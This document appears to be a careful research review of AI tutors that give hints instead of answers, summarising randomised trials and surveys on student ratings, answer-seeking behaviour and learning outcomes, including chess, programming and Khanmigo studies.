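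The extra analysis made little difference to the essays. Among the students whose essays the researchers analysed, 12 of 30 with MAIKE (40%) and 13 of 32 in the control group (41%) improved their scores. Three students in the control group got lower scores on their final essays, while nobody with MAIKE did. The groups rated their chatbots similarly.

MAIKE seems to have shifted students' messages toward the ideas in their essays. About 56% of its users' messages were about ideas, compared with 44% in the control group, where more messages were about wording and other surface matters. MAIKE users who more often made a substantive edit after discussing ideas tended to improve more. That pattern didn't appear in the control group, but it was one of 13 the researchers checked, so it could be a coincidence.

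The trial was too small to show that the two chatbots were equally good. The essay scores were imprecise, and the researchers dropped two of the five scoring criteria because the teachers agreed on them no more often than chance. MAIKE may have been at a disadvantage because it typically took 18 seconds to reply, compared with four for the control chatbot. The results are a reason to doubt that an elaborate diagnosis brings a large improvement within one session. They don't show whether it helps students learn to write, because the students took no later test without AI.

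### What a tutor needs besides refusal

Designers of a hint-based tutor have to decide what it should do as well as what it should hold back. Giving it correct content probably has the best evidence. The Harvard and chemistry tutors both had correct answers in their prompts, as did the hint-based tutor in the Turkish school, where the answer key seems to explain much of the lead in practice scores. A tutor that has the wrong solution will give hints that lead towards it. An answer key isn't always necessary, though, since the guided version of ChatGPT in the Chinese analytics courses did well without one.

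The evidence for diagnosis is more mixed. Students in Tennessee recovered better when the tutor responded to their mistakes, and in the chemistry sessions these responses helped more the longer a student was stuck. But MAIKE's much more detailed diagnosis didn't clearly improve essays. A tutor may only need to identify a specific mistake and explain what is wrong, as the guided tutor did with the cobalt problem, without building a full profile of the student.

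A tutor also needs a way to help students when hints don't work. It could move from questions to an explanation of the mistake, then to a worked step, and finally to the solution. The Harvard and Tennessee tutors both let students see solutions eventually, so their results don't support a tutor that never gives them. None of these trials compared the two approaches, though the chemistry sessions suggest that endless questions may drive some students away.

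But students can exploit any such route. If a tutor gives the solution after three messages of "I don't know", some students will learn to send three, much as users of the Cognitive Tutors clicked through to the last hint. NUMI's strict rule is one way to deal with this. Students could get the solution to a problem they had failed, but they then had to solve three more in a row, so the solution helped them only if they could use it on the next problem.

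## What learners say: ratings and perceived learning

Students sometimes, but not always, rate hint-based tutors lower than tutors that give more direct help. In a robotics course, students rated a Socratic tutor lower than one that taught them to write better prompts. In an online experiment with 400 adults, people who used a Socratic tutor were less frustrated and felt they had learned more than people who read explanations. The difference may depend on whether the tutor's questions get learners unstuck.

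### What each rating measures

When researchers ask learners to rate a tutor, they ask about at least four things.

| Rating | Typical question | What a high score can show | What it can hide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | Did the tutor help you solve the task? | The learner finished without much trouble | The tutor may have done the work |
| Enjoyment | Was the session interesting, or frustrating? | The learner may be willing to continue | An easy session may include little practice |
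| Usefulness | How helpful was the tutor for your quiz preparation? | The help suited what the learner wanted | The learner has not taken the quiz yet |
| Learning | How much did you learn? | The learner has a sense of progress | A smooth explanation can feel like understanding |

Even a direct question about learning gives only an impression, as the Harvard physics experiment showed.

A student who has used only one tutor can rate it but can't say whether another would have been better. In *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026), for example, programming students gave their hint-based tutor an average of 3.90, apparently out of 5, for the overall experience and 3.54 for the helpfulness of its follow-up questions. They might have rated an answer-giving tutor higher or lower. Random assignment partly solves this problem by letting researchers compare the average ratings of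 two groups, even if each person used only one tutor. The comparison still assumes that both groups have similar expectations of a good tutor.

### Lower ratings for a Socratic tutor in a robotics course

In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students in a graduate robotics course at EPFL, a Swiss university, to one of two tutors. The students used their assigned tutor in three lab sessions over six weeks, and the main results cover the 66 who attended the last session. Both tutors ran on GPT-5 and could use the course materials. One, the Socratic tutor, responded to requests with open-ended questions and did not give solutions.

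The other tutor taught students to write better prompts. If a prompt was vague or just asked for a solution, the tutor explained the problem and suggested two alternatives. It responded normally only after the student sent an acceptable prompt, so it was not a plain answer-giving tutor. But students could meet this requirement with little effort. In the last session, they pasted in 17 of its 35 suggested prompts without revising them.

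Students rated the Socratic tutor about 0.5 SD lower for helping them learn and 0.6 SD lower for helping them write useful prompts (p = 0.045 for both). They also rated it about 0.5 SD lower for solving the task, but that difference is less certain (p = 0.09). Brender and colleagues say students found the Socratic tutor less efficient, but the question about solving the task, which is the closest to efficiency, had the weakest statistical evidence.

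The students had some reason to find the Socratic tutor less efficient. In the first session, the Socratic group did 0.8 SD worse on the programming tasks, though the two groups did about equally well in the later sessions.

The Socratic group's advantage in learning appeared only in the third session, when its scores rose 0.72 SD more from the pre-lab test to the post-lab test (95% CI 0.14 to 1.30). But the group had started that session 0.52 SD behind, so it finished only about 0.20 SD ahead, which could easily be due to chance in a sample this small. The low starting score may also explain part of the larger gain, because a group that happens to score low on one test tends to score closer to average on the next.

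In a later three-week project where students could use an unrestricted chatbot, 13 of the 29 users from the Socratic group mainly wrote prompts aimed at understanding, compared with 4 of the 23 users from the other group. Students chose whether to use the chatbot, so these users may not be typical of their groups.

Some learners may dislike extra steps in general rather than hints. In an earlier study by the same team, *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (2025), 58 robotics students worked with ChatGPT, some of them through an interface that encouraged better prompts. Most didn't see its relevance and resisted changing their habits.

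### Higher ratings for questions than for explanations

In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) incorrectly predicted both that learners would find Socratic tutoring more demanding than explanations and that they would learn no more from it.

The 400 participants were American adults who could not yet write an equation for a simple fencing problem. Each person tried three practice problems and received one of four kinds of feedback after each attempt. One group saw only the correct equation. Another also got a prepared explanation, and a third got the same explanation plus a few sentences from a language model about their mistake. The last group chatted with a Socratic tutor, which broke the problem into smaller questions and revealed the equation only if the participant had not found it after six replies.

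The Socratic group spent 13.3 minutes on the session, nearly twice as long as the others. Compared with the two groups that only read explanations, its members found the session 0.38 SD more interesting and 0.39 SD less frustrating. They also felt 0.52 SD better prepared for the test and rated the effort and emotional strain lower. They scored 0.24 SD higher on harder versions of the practice problems (p = 0.048), but did no better on two questions that went beyond what they had practised.

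Ratings matched test scores less closely when it came to explanations. The three groups that received an explanation, including the Socratic group, rated the feedback 0.45 SD more effective than did the group that saw only the correct equation, but their test scores were not reliably higher. Learners may therefore appreciate an explanation even when they learn little more from it than from the answer alone.

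The Socratic tutor may have been popular because it usually led people to the solution. Participants reached the correct equation with its help after 131 of their 206 errors. Within the Socratic group, each error corrected this way was associated with 0.43 SD less frustration, after adjusting for how many problems the person had solved on the first attempt. This is a correlation, and people who are good at following hints may be less easily frustrated anyway. The explanation groups also had no chatbot, so some of the Socratic group's extra interest may have come from having a conversation.

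Success during practice may also be why the Turkish students valued their hint-based tutor.

### When questions leave learners stuck

Learners get more frustrated when a tutor keeps asking questions and they make no progress. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, had 131 adults complete three Python tasks, each with a different tutor. One tutor gave answers on request and another only asked questions. A third started with questions, gave more help if learners stalled and reduced it once they made progress. People found this adaptive tutor less frustrating than the one that only asked questions. The same people used both, so the difference can't come from one group being more patient than the other.

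School students made similar complaints about CoSMoAgent, an AI agent for science and computing projects. In *A Theory-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent Supporting Open-Ended STEM+C Learning* (2026), one student called it "broken". Another, whose group was lost and wanted to be walked through the task, said that "all [CoSMoAgent] did was ask us questions." Some students turned to their partners and worked out solutions together, so the questions may still have done some good. Educators in the study thought that students had become used to getting immediate help from ChatGPT.

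Deadlines probably make tutors that give hints less popular. Students under severe time pressure resisted Socratic sequences they could not skip, according to *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026). But the same students rejected correct AI solutions that used methods from outside their syllabus, so even learners in a hurry may not be satisfied with just any answer.

In *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)*, Rumble, Zarrin and colleagues (2026) surveyed eight students about an AI tutor piloted on a master's course in machine learning at Abertay University in Dundee. Most found the tutor's questions useful, but few felt that it adapted when they were unsure. Its adaptation had looked reliable in the team's earlier test on 14,143 exchanges with simulated learners. With only eight students, one or two different answers could change the survey results.

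### A popular homework tutor with no clear effect on quizzes

MBA students at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management preferred a homework tutor to ordinary ChatGPT, but the tutor did not improve their quiz scores. Robert Bray and Sébastien Martin, who teach there, built the tutor on GPT-4o and instructed it to give small hints and not to "blurt out the answer". Before each of the 19 quizzes in a data-analytics course, Bray randomly assigned half the students to do the homework with the tutor and the other half with ChatGPT.

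Kellogg Insight's *Say Hello to Your New AI Study Buddy* (2026) reports that 47% of students had a "very positive experience" with the tutor, compared with 26% for ChatGPT. The tutor was rated "very helpful" by 40% of students, and ChatGPT by 30%. Students spent about the same amount of time on the homework and got similar quiz scores with either one.

*A Tutorial on Teaching Data Analytics with Generative AI* (Bray, 2024) reported better results for the tutor in two 2024 classes. The tutor raised scores on a four-point quiz by 0.16 points in an elective class (p = 0.025), but by only 0.05 points in a compulsory one (p = 0.31). Students in the elective class also tended to think they would have learned less from the other version of the homework. The later finding of no meaningful difference suggests that the elective students' gain was partly luck, or specific to that class. Students could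 use ChatGPT during quizzes in this course, so neither result shows what they could do alone.

The high ratings may also have had little to do with hints. The 2024 tutor had the questions and an answer key, and it took students through the homework one problem at a time. The comparison group had a file of exercises with a button that revealed each solution, and had to copy anything they wanted to ask about into ChatGPT. Bray thinks students like homework that feels more like a video game. He also found that unless he wrote the hints himself, ChatGPT tended to include the full answer in them. Some students may therefore have been comparing a convenient tutor that often gave answers with a less convenient chatbot that always gave them.

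The Kellogg design did have an advantage over most surveys. Bray reassigned the tools for each quiz, so most students would have used both and could compare them when rating each one.

### Advice that raised both usefulness and exam scores

Students can come to value a chatbot more, and learn more with it, without any change to the chatbot. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, tested this in an econometrics course at a Chilean university, where all students could use a version of ChatGPT built around the course materials. Before the final exam, about half of the students, chosen at random, received three emails advising them to work through problems step by step with the chatbot, generate practice questions and check its answers.

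Among the 289 students in the analysis, those who received the advice rated the chatbot 1.4 points (0.38 SD) more useful on a scale from 0 to 10. They scored 0.21 SD higher on the exam and were about 12 percentage points more likely to pass. Business students answered both open-response and multiple-choice questions, and their gain came only from the open-response ones. About a third of the comparison group had also seen the advice, often through friends, so its effect on students who read it was probably larger than these differences.

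In an earlier part of the experiment, before the midterm, Gallegos sent a random third of students emails encouraging them to use the chatbot. These students were more likely to use it, but they rated it no more useful than other students did and got similar marks. This makes it less likely that emails about the tool raised its rating simply by suggesting that it was useful.

Students who received the emailed advice on how to learn with the chatbot were also 10 percentage points more likely to report using it largely as a tutor. These self-reports are weaker evidence than the exam scores, because the students had just been told by email that this was the right way to use it.

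Both groups had the same chatbot and could ask it for solutions, so the experiment doesn't compare hints with answers. But it shows that perceived usefulness and learning can improve together. Students in the comparison group rated the chatbot 2.6 out of 5 for helping them learn over the semester, well below problem sets (4.4) and sessions with teaching assistants (3.7).

### Preferring one tutor and learning from the other

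People who try both kinds of help sometimes prefer one but say they learned more from the other. For *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes*, Chen, Molnar and colleagues (2025) asked 41 university instructors and teaching staff to discuss a problem from their own teaching with each of two chatbots for ten minutes. One chatbot asked short reflective questions, and the other gave long lists of suggestions.

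In interviews afterwards, 21 participants preferred the chatbot that gave suggestions and 13 preferred the Socratic one, which asked questions. When the researchers asked what they had learned and how, 18 credited the Socratic chatbot and 13 the other. Only 39% of participants named the same chatbot both times. One who disliked the questions said, "I just want it to give me the solution", while another participant found a list of ten suggestions overwhelming.

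Ordinary ratings would not have shown most of this. Participants rated both chatbots about equally for clarity, tone, validation and how well they prompted reflection. They rated the suggestions higher only for being easy to act on.

The participants took no test, so nobody knows which chatbot taught them more. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of teaching style, because the Socratic chatbot ran on a specially trained version of Llama 2, an older and smaller model, while the other used ChatGPT. With a better model, the Socratic chatbot might have asked more helpful questions.

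### What students say they want

Students can strongly favour hints when they describe an ideal tutor. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 330 pupils in grades 7 to 11 at three Chinese schools what an AI tutor should do when they are stuck on a mathematics problem. Hints that would let them continue thinking were the choice of 65.6%, while 17.5% wanted more time and only ten pupils (3.0%) wanted the tutor to give the correct answer directly. In their open-ended responses, 54.9% said that an AI tutor should never give the answer directly.

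Although they liked hints, only 13.9% wanted the tutor to use Socratic questions to ask what they didn't understand. If a tutor could tell when they were stuck, 52.4% wanted it to start with small hints and gradually give more help, which was the most popular choice.

The survey probably overstates how many pupils would turn down an answer. People tend to give survey responses that reflect well on them (social desirability bias), and most pupils know that adults disapprove of copying. The survey was voluntary and anonymous, but the invitations came through teachers. The open-ended question also asked what an AI tutor should never do, and "give the answer" is an obvious reply. A pupil could sincerely write that in class and still want the answer later that night.

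Other surveys have found much more interest in direct help. In *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2026), 68% of students preferred direct responses, while 62% of educators preferred indirect ones. Ahtisham and colleagues cite surveys of college students in science and technology subjects, where 46% used AI as a shortcut to answers and 54% used it to support their own reasoning. Social desirability can't account for the whole gap between these figures and the 3.0%, because the students and the questions were different. The Chinese pupils were asked whether they wanted the correct answer. A programmer who asks for a "direct" response may instead want a clear explanation of an error.

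Students who help to design a tutor may also ask for hints. In *Towards SocratiCode*, Lucas, Bihani and colleagues (2026) worked for four weeks with two eleventh-graders learning Python from a chatbot. The researchers revised its prompt in response to the students' feedback, and by the end it paused for replies and gave hints before solutions. But the students were interns on the research team, with a teaching assistant and weekly meetings with a computer scientist, so they had more help and more reason to be patient than most people who use a chatbot for homework.

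Researchers could get more candid answers by asking students what they did the last time they were stuck, instead of what a good tutor should do. They could then check a sample of the answers against chat logs.

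## What learners choose when answers are available

When learners can get a full solution with one click, many do, including some who believe they would be better off without it. In a programming course whose tutor had a "See Solution" button, half the students pressed it at least once. In an online experiment where people could ask a chatbot for anything, 61% said they had used it mainly to get answers. Chess players with a button that revealed the best move pressed it more over the weeks, and they improved less than half as much as players without the button.

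Of these studies, only the chess experiment gave everyone hints and randomly gave some people answers as well, so it is the best evidence of how such a choice affects learning. The other two are more useful for seeing who asks for answers, and when.

### A "See Solution" button in a programming course

*Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants* (Kapoor, Denny and colleagues, 2026) covers 885 students in one weekly lab of an introductory programming course in Australasia. The students had to write one short function in C and fix the bugs in two others. They could get help from a chatbot set up not to show any code. Once they had started a conversation, they could also press "See Solution" to get working code with an explanation. The lecturers demonstrated the button in class and told students they could use it without penalty.

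Half the students never pressed the solution button. Another 18% used it for one problem, 18% for two and 14% for all three. Use also varied between problems. About 39% of students asked for the solution to the first problem and 38% for the third, but only 17% did so for the second, where the bug was a wrong starting value in a loop. The instructions for the first problem told students to begin by asking the chatbot to write the function, which it refused to do. Some may have pressed the button because they had just been told to ask for code.

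Students who looked at all three solutions averaged 66 on the course's supervised pen-and-paper exams, compared with 72 or 73 for every other group. Looking at the solutions probably didn't cause this gap. The three exercises counted for 0.1% of the course grade, and copying them could hardly have lowered an average over three exams by seven points. More likely, students who were already struggling needed more help. Even so, 48% of students in the bottom quarter of the course never pressed the solution button, while 42% of those in the top quarter pressed it at least once.

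Students often said they looked because they were short of time, but the logs only partly support this. Of the 258 students who started on the day of the deadline, 50% used the button, the same share as among the 88 who started six days earlier. The weakest quarter made 52% of their solution requests on the last day, when they also did 52% of their work. But starting date is a crude measure of time pressure, since a student with an essay due can be short of time on any day.

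In written comments, students most often said they used the button to get unstuck or to check an answer. Some admitted to laziness, and one wrote, "don't give us the option to be lazy." Those who avoided it mostly said they would learn more by solving the problem themselves. Others said the hints were enough, or that looking felt like cheating even though the lecturers had allowed it. Of the 440 students who used the button, 37 (8.4%) solved at least one problem before first pressing the button for it.

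The hints were at a disadvantage because the chatbot was given a student's code and messages but not the text of the problem. Kapoor and colleagues left the text out so that students would practise writing good prompts, but included it when generating solutions. Poor hints may have led some students to use the button, but were probably not the main reason, since only 6% disagreed that the chatbot's replies were correct or helpful.

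### A chess tutor with and without a reveal button

Stefanos Poulidis of the business school INSEAD, working with Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, gave an answer button to some chess players but not others. The Bastanis had also worked on the Turkish experiment. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that the players were 216 chess club members with at least a year of training, about half of them aged 18 or under. They trained at home for 12 weeks and received $10, plus bonuses of up to $150.

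In the training described on the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, everyone played against a chess program set to their own level. At important positions, the app alerted players that there was a best move to find, without showing it. After they moved, the app either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them what they had missed and explained why it mattered. Players in one randomly chosen group could also press a button at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a possible continuation.

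Both groups of players therefore had a hint-based tutor that gave the answer after an attempt, but those with the button could also get the answer before trying.

Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that by the end, players without the button had improved by 64% and players with it by 30%. The players with the button had done better during training, although the others eventually caught up. Knowledge at Wharton reports that follow-up tests weeks later still showed a difference in what players could do without help.

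The button seems to have reduced how much players learned, but the training still seems to have helped. Glessmer notes that both groups improved more than club members who had not taken part. This comparison is weaker than the one between the two groups, because people who sign up for 12 weeks of extra training may already be keener than other members.

Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, so part of the difference may come from practising less. The rest seems to come from how they used the button. Requests did the most harm on positions that were difficult but within the player's ability, and little harm on very easy or very hard ones. Players decided when to ask, so this finding is less certain than the overall result. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study were harmed less, but stronger players were harmed no less than weaker ones.

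Players pressed the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times per game by the twelfth, or once every three or four moves. They seem to have known that they were using it too much. Many said in surveys that pressing it reduced their sense of accomplishment, and one told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on."

When the researchers asked players who had the button what kind of training they would like in future, the most popular answer, chosen by 40%, was training without tips. Glessmer interprets this as a wish to avoid temptation, though some players may have found the tips annoying. But players had clicked the button more each week, so someone who saw only the clicks would have concluded that they liked it more and more.

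The result may not apply to every kind of help on request. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), a meta-analysis of tutoring software in American schools, found a statistically significant benefit from hints that students could request, but not from hints that the software gave "just in time". The difference between the two effects could still be due to chance, so this doesn't show that requested hints work better. The finding is also compatible with the chess result, because a requested hint may leave the student with work to do, whereas the chess button gave away the move at once. The meta-analysis adds that the benefit of help on request may depend on how well students regulate their own learning, which the chess players had trouble doing.

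### Asking the same chatbot for answers or hints

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three withdrawal experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. (A different team ran the Maryland trial.) People in the AI group worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then lost access without warning and were given three more problems to solve alone. The control group never had AI. Everyone could skip problems, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

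In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the control group. That gap is probably inflated, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could pass this check by copying answers. Exclusions removed about a quarter of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so the control group lost more of its weaker members.

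The second experiment avoided this problem by testing everyone on three easy fraction problems before the AI became available. The gap shrank to six percentage points. The AI group solved 71% and the control group 77%, an effect of −0.20 SD (95% CI −0.36 to −0.03). In the third experiment, which used reading-comprehension questions, the AI group solved 76% of the final ones and the control group 89%. People who had used AI skipped significantly more problems in the first and third experiments, but not in the second.

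At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the AI. The table compares their results on the final problems with the control group's.

| Main use of the AI | People | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped | Change in share solved since the pretest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Getting answers | 189 (61%) | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
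| Hints or clarification | 82 (27%) | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| None | 37 (12%) | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control group, no AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the 11-point gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers does not show that hints protected people from the harm that answers did. Liu and colleagues also warn that these differences are not necessarily causal.

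Such comparisons can be misleading. The people who ignored the AI solved 89% of the final problems, while the control group solved 77%. Both groups practised without the AI, so it can hardly explain the difference. The people who ignored it were probably more careful, more confident or better at fractions to begin with. The groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly, but three easy problems are a poor measure of such differences.

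People who asked for hints may have differed from people who asked for answers in the same ways. Their results were similar to the control group's, but this doesn't show that hints had no effect. A fair comparison would be with control group members who would have asked for hints if they could, and nobody knows who they were.

The experiment also can't show what would happen if a guardrail forced hints on the 61% who wanted answers. They might have learned more, or they might have skipped more problems. The chatbot would give either hints or answers, so the learners who got hints were those who wanted them.

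The choice of answers is also less surprising because the researchers encouraged people to use the AI and told them they could ask for "hints, answers, or solutions". Everyone received $3.40 however many problems they solved. Glessmer objects that flat pay gives people a strong reason to be quick and little reason to think, especially when the AI disappears after a dozen questions. Pay alone can't explain the difference between the two groups, since it was the same for both. But people who had just spent several minutes copying answers may have been less willing to start working for the same money, in which case part of the effect is a loss of patience rather than of skill.

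In August, Abel (2026) registered an experiment, *Conditions of AI Engagement in Learning*, meant to distinguish help that supports later independent work from help that replaces it. In four of its five arms, people can open a menu of AI-generated hints beside each question as often as they like.

### Why choices differ from stated preferences

By contrast, only 3.0% of the Chinese pupils surveyed by Li and colleagues wanted a tutor to give them the answer when they were stuck. Part of the difference must come from comparing different people in different situations, but the chess players show that the same person can think an answer is harmful and still ask for it.

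People may also fail to notice or report changes in their habits. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* cites surveys in which students report little change in how they study since generative AI arrived. But the paper also analyzes 3.2 million learning interactions over ten years on the mathematics platform ALEKS, and finds that AI has reduced the time students spend on problems.

*Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* reports that most students preferred direct help, and links this preference to deadlines and the need to get past an error. But when asked how far a tool should be allowed to go, students most often chose a step-by-step plan, which is well short of finished code. Human tutors respond to time pressure too. Kapoor and colleagues cite interviews in which teaching assistants admitted giving away solutions when many students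 were waiting.

Grades can also make answers more attractive, because homework usually earns marks for being right, however the student got there. This may be one reason students in the Turkish experiment, where practice scores counted, so often asked for the answer. But some students still ask for answers when the work doesn't count toward their grades. In *ClassAid*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observed 54 graduate students using an AI assistant in a class that did not count toward their final grades. The instructor set it to give only hints at first, then relaxed the setting when nobody had finished a task after ten minutes. In a sample of 274 questions, 99 (36%) were requests for a direct answer.

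Those students had only 50 minutes and were using a charting language that was new to nearly all of them, so they had reason to want quick help. They also tended to agree that they would like to set the assistant's mode themselves, with an average rating of 5.44 on a seven-point scale. The chess result suggests that this control could lead them to learn somewhat less, although the students may have been thinking only of the times when hints weren't enough.

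Low stakes can have a similar effect to grades. They give a student less reason to copy, but also less reason to make an effort. The adults in Liu and colleagues' experiments may never have cared about getting better at fractions, and many of the programming students may not have wanted to spend an evening on an exercise that counted for a tiny fraction of their grade.

Fatigue probably matters too, although none of the three main studies measured it directly. Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to AI's speed, so working alone starts to feel slower and harder. Each request would then make the next one more tempting. This would fit the growing use of the chess button, but so would the simpler explanation that players got bored over the 12 weeks.

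Economists can explain why people might be better off without an option they freely choose. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a junior researcher who is tempted by immediate rewards and finds self-control difficult. Having AI available can leave her worse off even if she never uses it, because resisting it takes effort. In standard theory, by contrast, an extra option can't hurt someone who is free to ignore it. Having AI available can also push her towards a short project with an immediate reward and away from a longer one with a larger reward later.

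The chess players who wanted no tips in future may have had a similar drawback in mind. But in the model, taking AI away isn't always better, since under some conditions AI leads the researcher to acquire more skill. The model is also theoretical and doesn't show how common either case is.

Some students choose worked solutions even when AI doesn't provide them. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026), students rated an AI-supported format highly for usability, but when they later chose their own materials for a course task, they often picked a fixed worked example instead. The researchers suggest that students weigh the effort a resource demands against how useful it is for the task. A student could therefore sincerely rate a tutor highly and still not use it.

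However, students don't always prefer to see the solution. In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), two groups of 39 students used training software that let them say, for each of ten problems, whether they wanted to solve it themselves, study a worked example or use a third format. Solving was the most common choice in both groups, at 43.1% and 61.5%, while students chose worked examples 25.4% and 21.8% of the time. The software often overrode students' choices, which may have affected their later ones. Students were also choosing a format for a whole problem, and it is easier to choose to solve a problem yourself than to resist an answer after being stuck for ten minutes.

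### When taking the answer makes sense

Temptation is only one reason a student might take an answer. She may have tried everything she knows, or she may have a different goal. If she needs the line parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0 only to finish a diagram for a physics report, she can reasonably take the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and spend her time on the physics.

The studies give some support to this view. Students who looked at one or two solutions in the programming lab did about as well on their exams as those who looked at none. One student described asking the chatbot five or six questions, then looking at the solution to check their reasoning. Another worked backwards from the solution to understand it. In the chess experiment, asking for help with positions far beyond a player's ability did little harm, perhaps because the player was unlikely to find the move anyway.

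This defence is weaker for people who think they ask too often, as many of the chess players did. They had joined the programme to get better at chess, so a different goal can't easily explain why they kept pressing the button. The defence also doesn't cover students who plan to study the solution later but never do, much like those who clicked through hints in older tutoring software.

A count of solution requests doesn't distinguish these cases. In the programming lab, a click counted the same whether the student had just passed every test or had not written a line. Kapoor and colleagues could identify the 37 students who viewed a solution after solving the problem only because their system also recorded when each student's code passed. To judge the other requests, they would have needed to know how much each student had tried beforehand and what the student did with the solution afterwards.

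## Whether students keep using tutors that withhold answers

In most of the experiments so far, students used the tutor for a few sessions, often with someone there to make sure they did. A two-year trial of Khan Academy's Khanmigo in Tennessee gives a better idea of what students do once a hint-based tutor is an ordinary part of school. Nearly all the students tried it, but the typical student didn't use it on two out of three practice days. Students may have lost interest because Khanmigo wouldn't give them answers, but the trial can't confirm this, and other causes are at least as plausible.

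### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, the district where Oreopoulos and colleagues also tested NUMI. The trial ran through the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years and covered about 2,500 students who were behind in mathematics. These students already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of roughly four to eight with a teacher or specialist.

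In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, which picked exercises to match each student's latest test scores. Khanmigo appeared beside the exercises and was set to give hints, questions and next steps but not answers. Students could open it by clicking an icon, or click a ready-made request such as "Help me check my answer."

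The other grades carried on with their usual remedial work. In 14 of the 18 schools, this included practice software such as IXL or Zearn, none of which had a conversational AI. The trial therefore compares Khan Academy plus Khanmigo with a mixture of teaching and other software. No group had Khan Academy alone. *AI-Powered Tutoring*, the trial's registration (Oreopoulos, 2026), explains that everyone in the programme would get Khanmigo so that the researchers could estimate the effect of the full package as precisely as possible.

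### How much students used it

Students assigned to the programme practised for an average of 30 minutes a week and had 1.7 conversations with Khanmigo. These averages include students who had since left the remedial sessions. Those still attending in the second year averaged 45 minutes and 2.7 conversations. Students sent about four messages per conversation.

Oreopoulos and Low also matched messages to exercises for 563 students in the second year. Of these, 96% wrote to Khanmigo at least once. The median student wrote on 33% of the days they practised, and during 17% of the exercises in which they made a mistake. One in ten students wrote on at least 71% of their practice days.

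The students sent 94,485 messages during exercises, or about 168 each over the school year. They sent only slightly more messages in exercises where they made a mistake (1.1 on average) than in those where they didn't (0.8).

| Kind of message | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short answer to a question from Khanmigo | 39.4% | A number with no explanation |
| Click on a ready-made request | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer." |
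| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | Asking what "perpendicular" means |
| Little effort | 12.6% | "idk", or a request for the answer |
| Off topic | 9.3% | Asking for a joke |

Off-topic and low-effort messages together made up about 22% of the total. The researchers didn't count requests for the answer separately, so their share is unknown but below 12.6%. The largest group is hard to interpret because a student who types "48" may be making as little effort as possible or may just be answering the tutor's question.

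### Mathematics results

The main unassisted test was the one the district already gave three times a year. Students in the programme gained 1.3 national percentile ranks more per term than students in the comparison grades. The p-value is 0.039 by the usual method and 0.051 by one that allows for the small number of randomised groups (53 grades). The effects over a whole school year, with confidence intervals calculated from the reported standard errors, were:

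| School year | Average practice | Effect on test scores | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024–25 | 5.7 hours | 0.02 SD | −0.05 to 0.09 |
| 2025–26 | 10.8 hours | 0.08 SD | 0.00 to 0.17 |
| Both years combined | | 0.06 SD | −0.01 to 0.13 |

The programme probably helped a little and was cheap, at about $15 per student per year. The difference between the two years could easily be due to chance. Results from the state's test, the other main outcome, are still to come. They will be a useful check because Khan Academy used scores from the district's test to choose exercises, which may have prepared students unusually well for that test.

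Oreopoulos and Low calculated a larger figure, 0.14 SD, by scaling up the second-year effect to allow for the time that students had spent outside the programme. Khan prefers this figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He describes it as the gain among students who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year, but Oreopoulos and Low did not measure those students separately. The figure also covers the whole package, so it doesn't show what Khanmigo contributed.

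Oreopoulos and Low compared their result with an earlier, non-randomised study of Khan Academy without the AI tutor. In that study, ten hours of practice was associated with a gain of about 0.05 SD on the same test, or 0.09 SD in the classrooms that used the time best. Their Tennessee estimate is 0.07 SD for ten hours, so the gains look similar to those from practice alone.

This is weak evidence that Khanmigo added nothing. The 95% confidence interval for the Tennessee figure runs from about −0.01 to 0.15 SD, so the tutor could have helped noticeably or done slight harm. Students' low use of Khanmigo is a stronger reason to doubt that it contributed much. Students in the programme who mastered more skills per week also improved more on the test. After the researchers adjusted for skills mastered, students who chatted more with Khanmigo did not improve more. Students chose how much to do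 of each, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Children who never logged on

Low use is not unique to Khanmigo. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, ran two trials of an AI reading platform, one with 174 children in after-school programmes and one with 181 children during the school day. They randomly assigned some children to a human helper, who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. The rest used the platform alone.

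Staff were supposed to give every child at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Of the children working alone, 39% in the first district and 47% in the second never used the platform. Average use was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second, far below the 30 minutes the provider said children needed to benefit. Children who used it were more likely to be good readers already.

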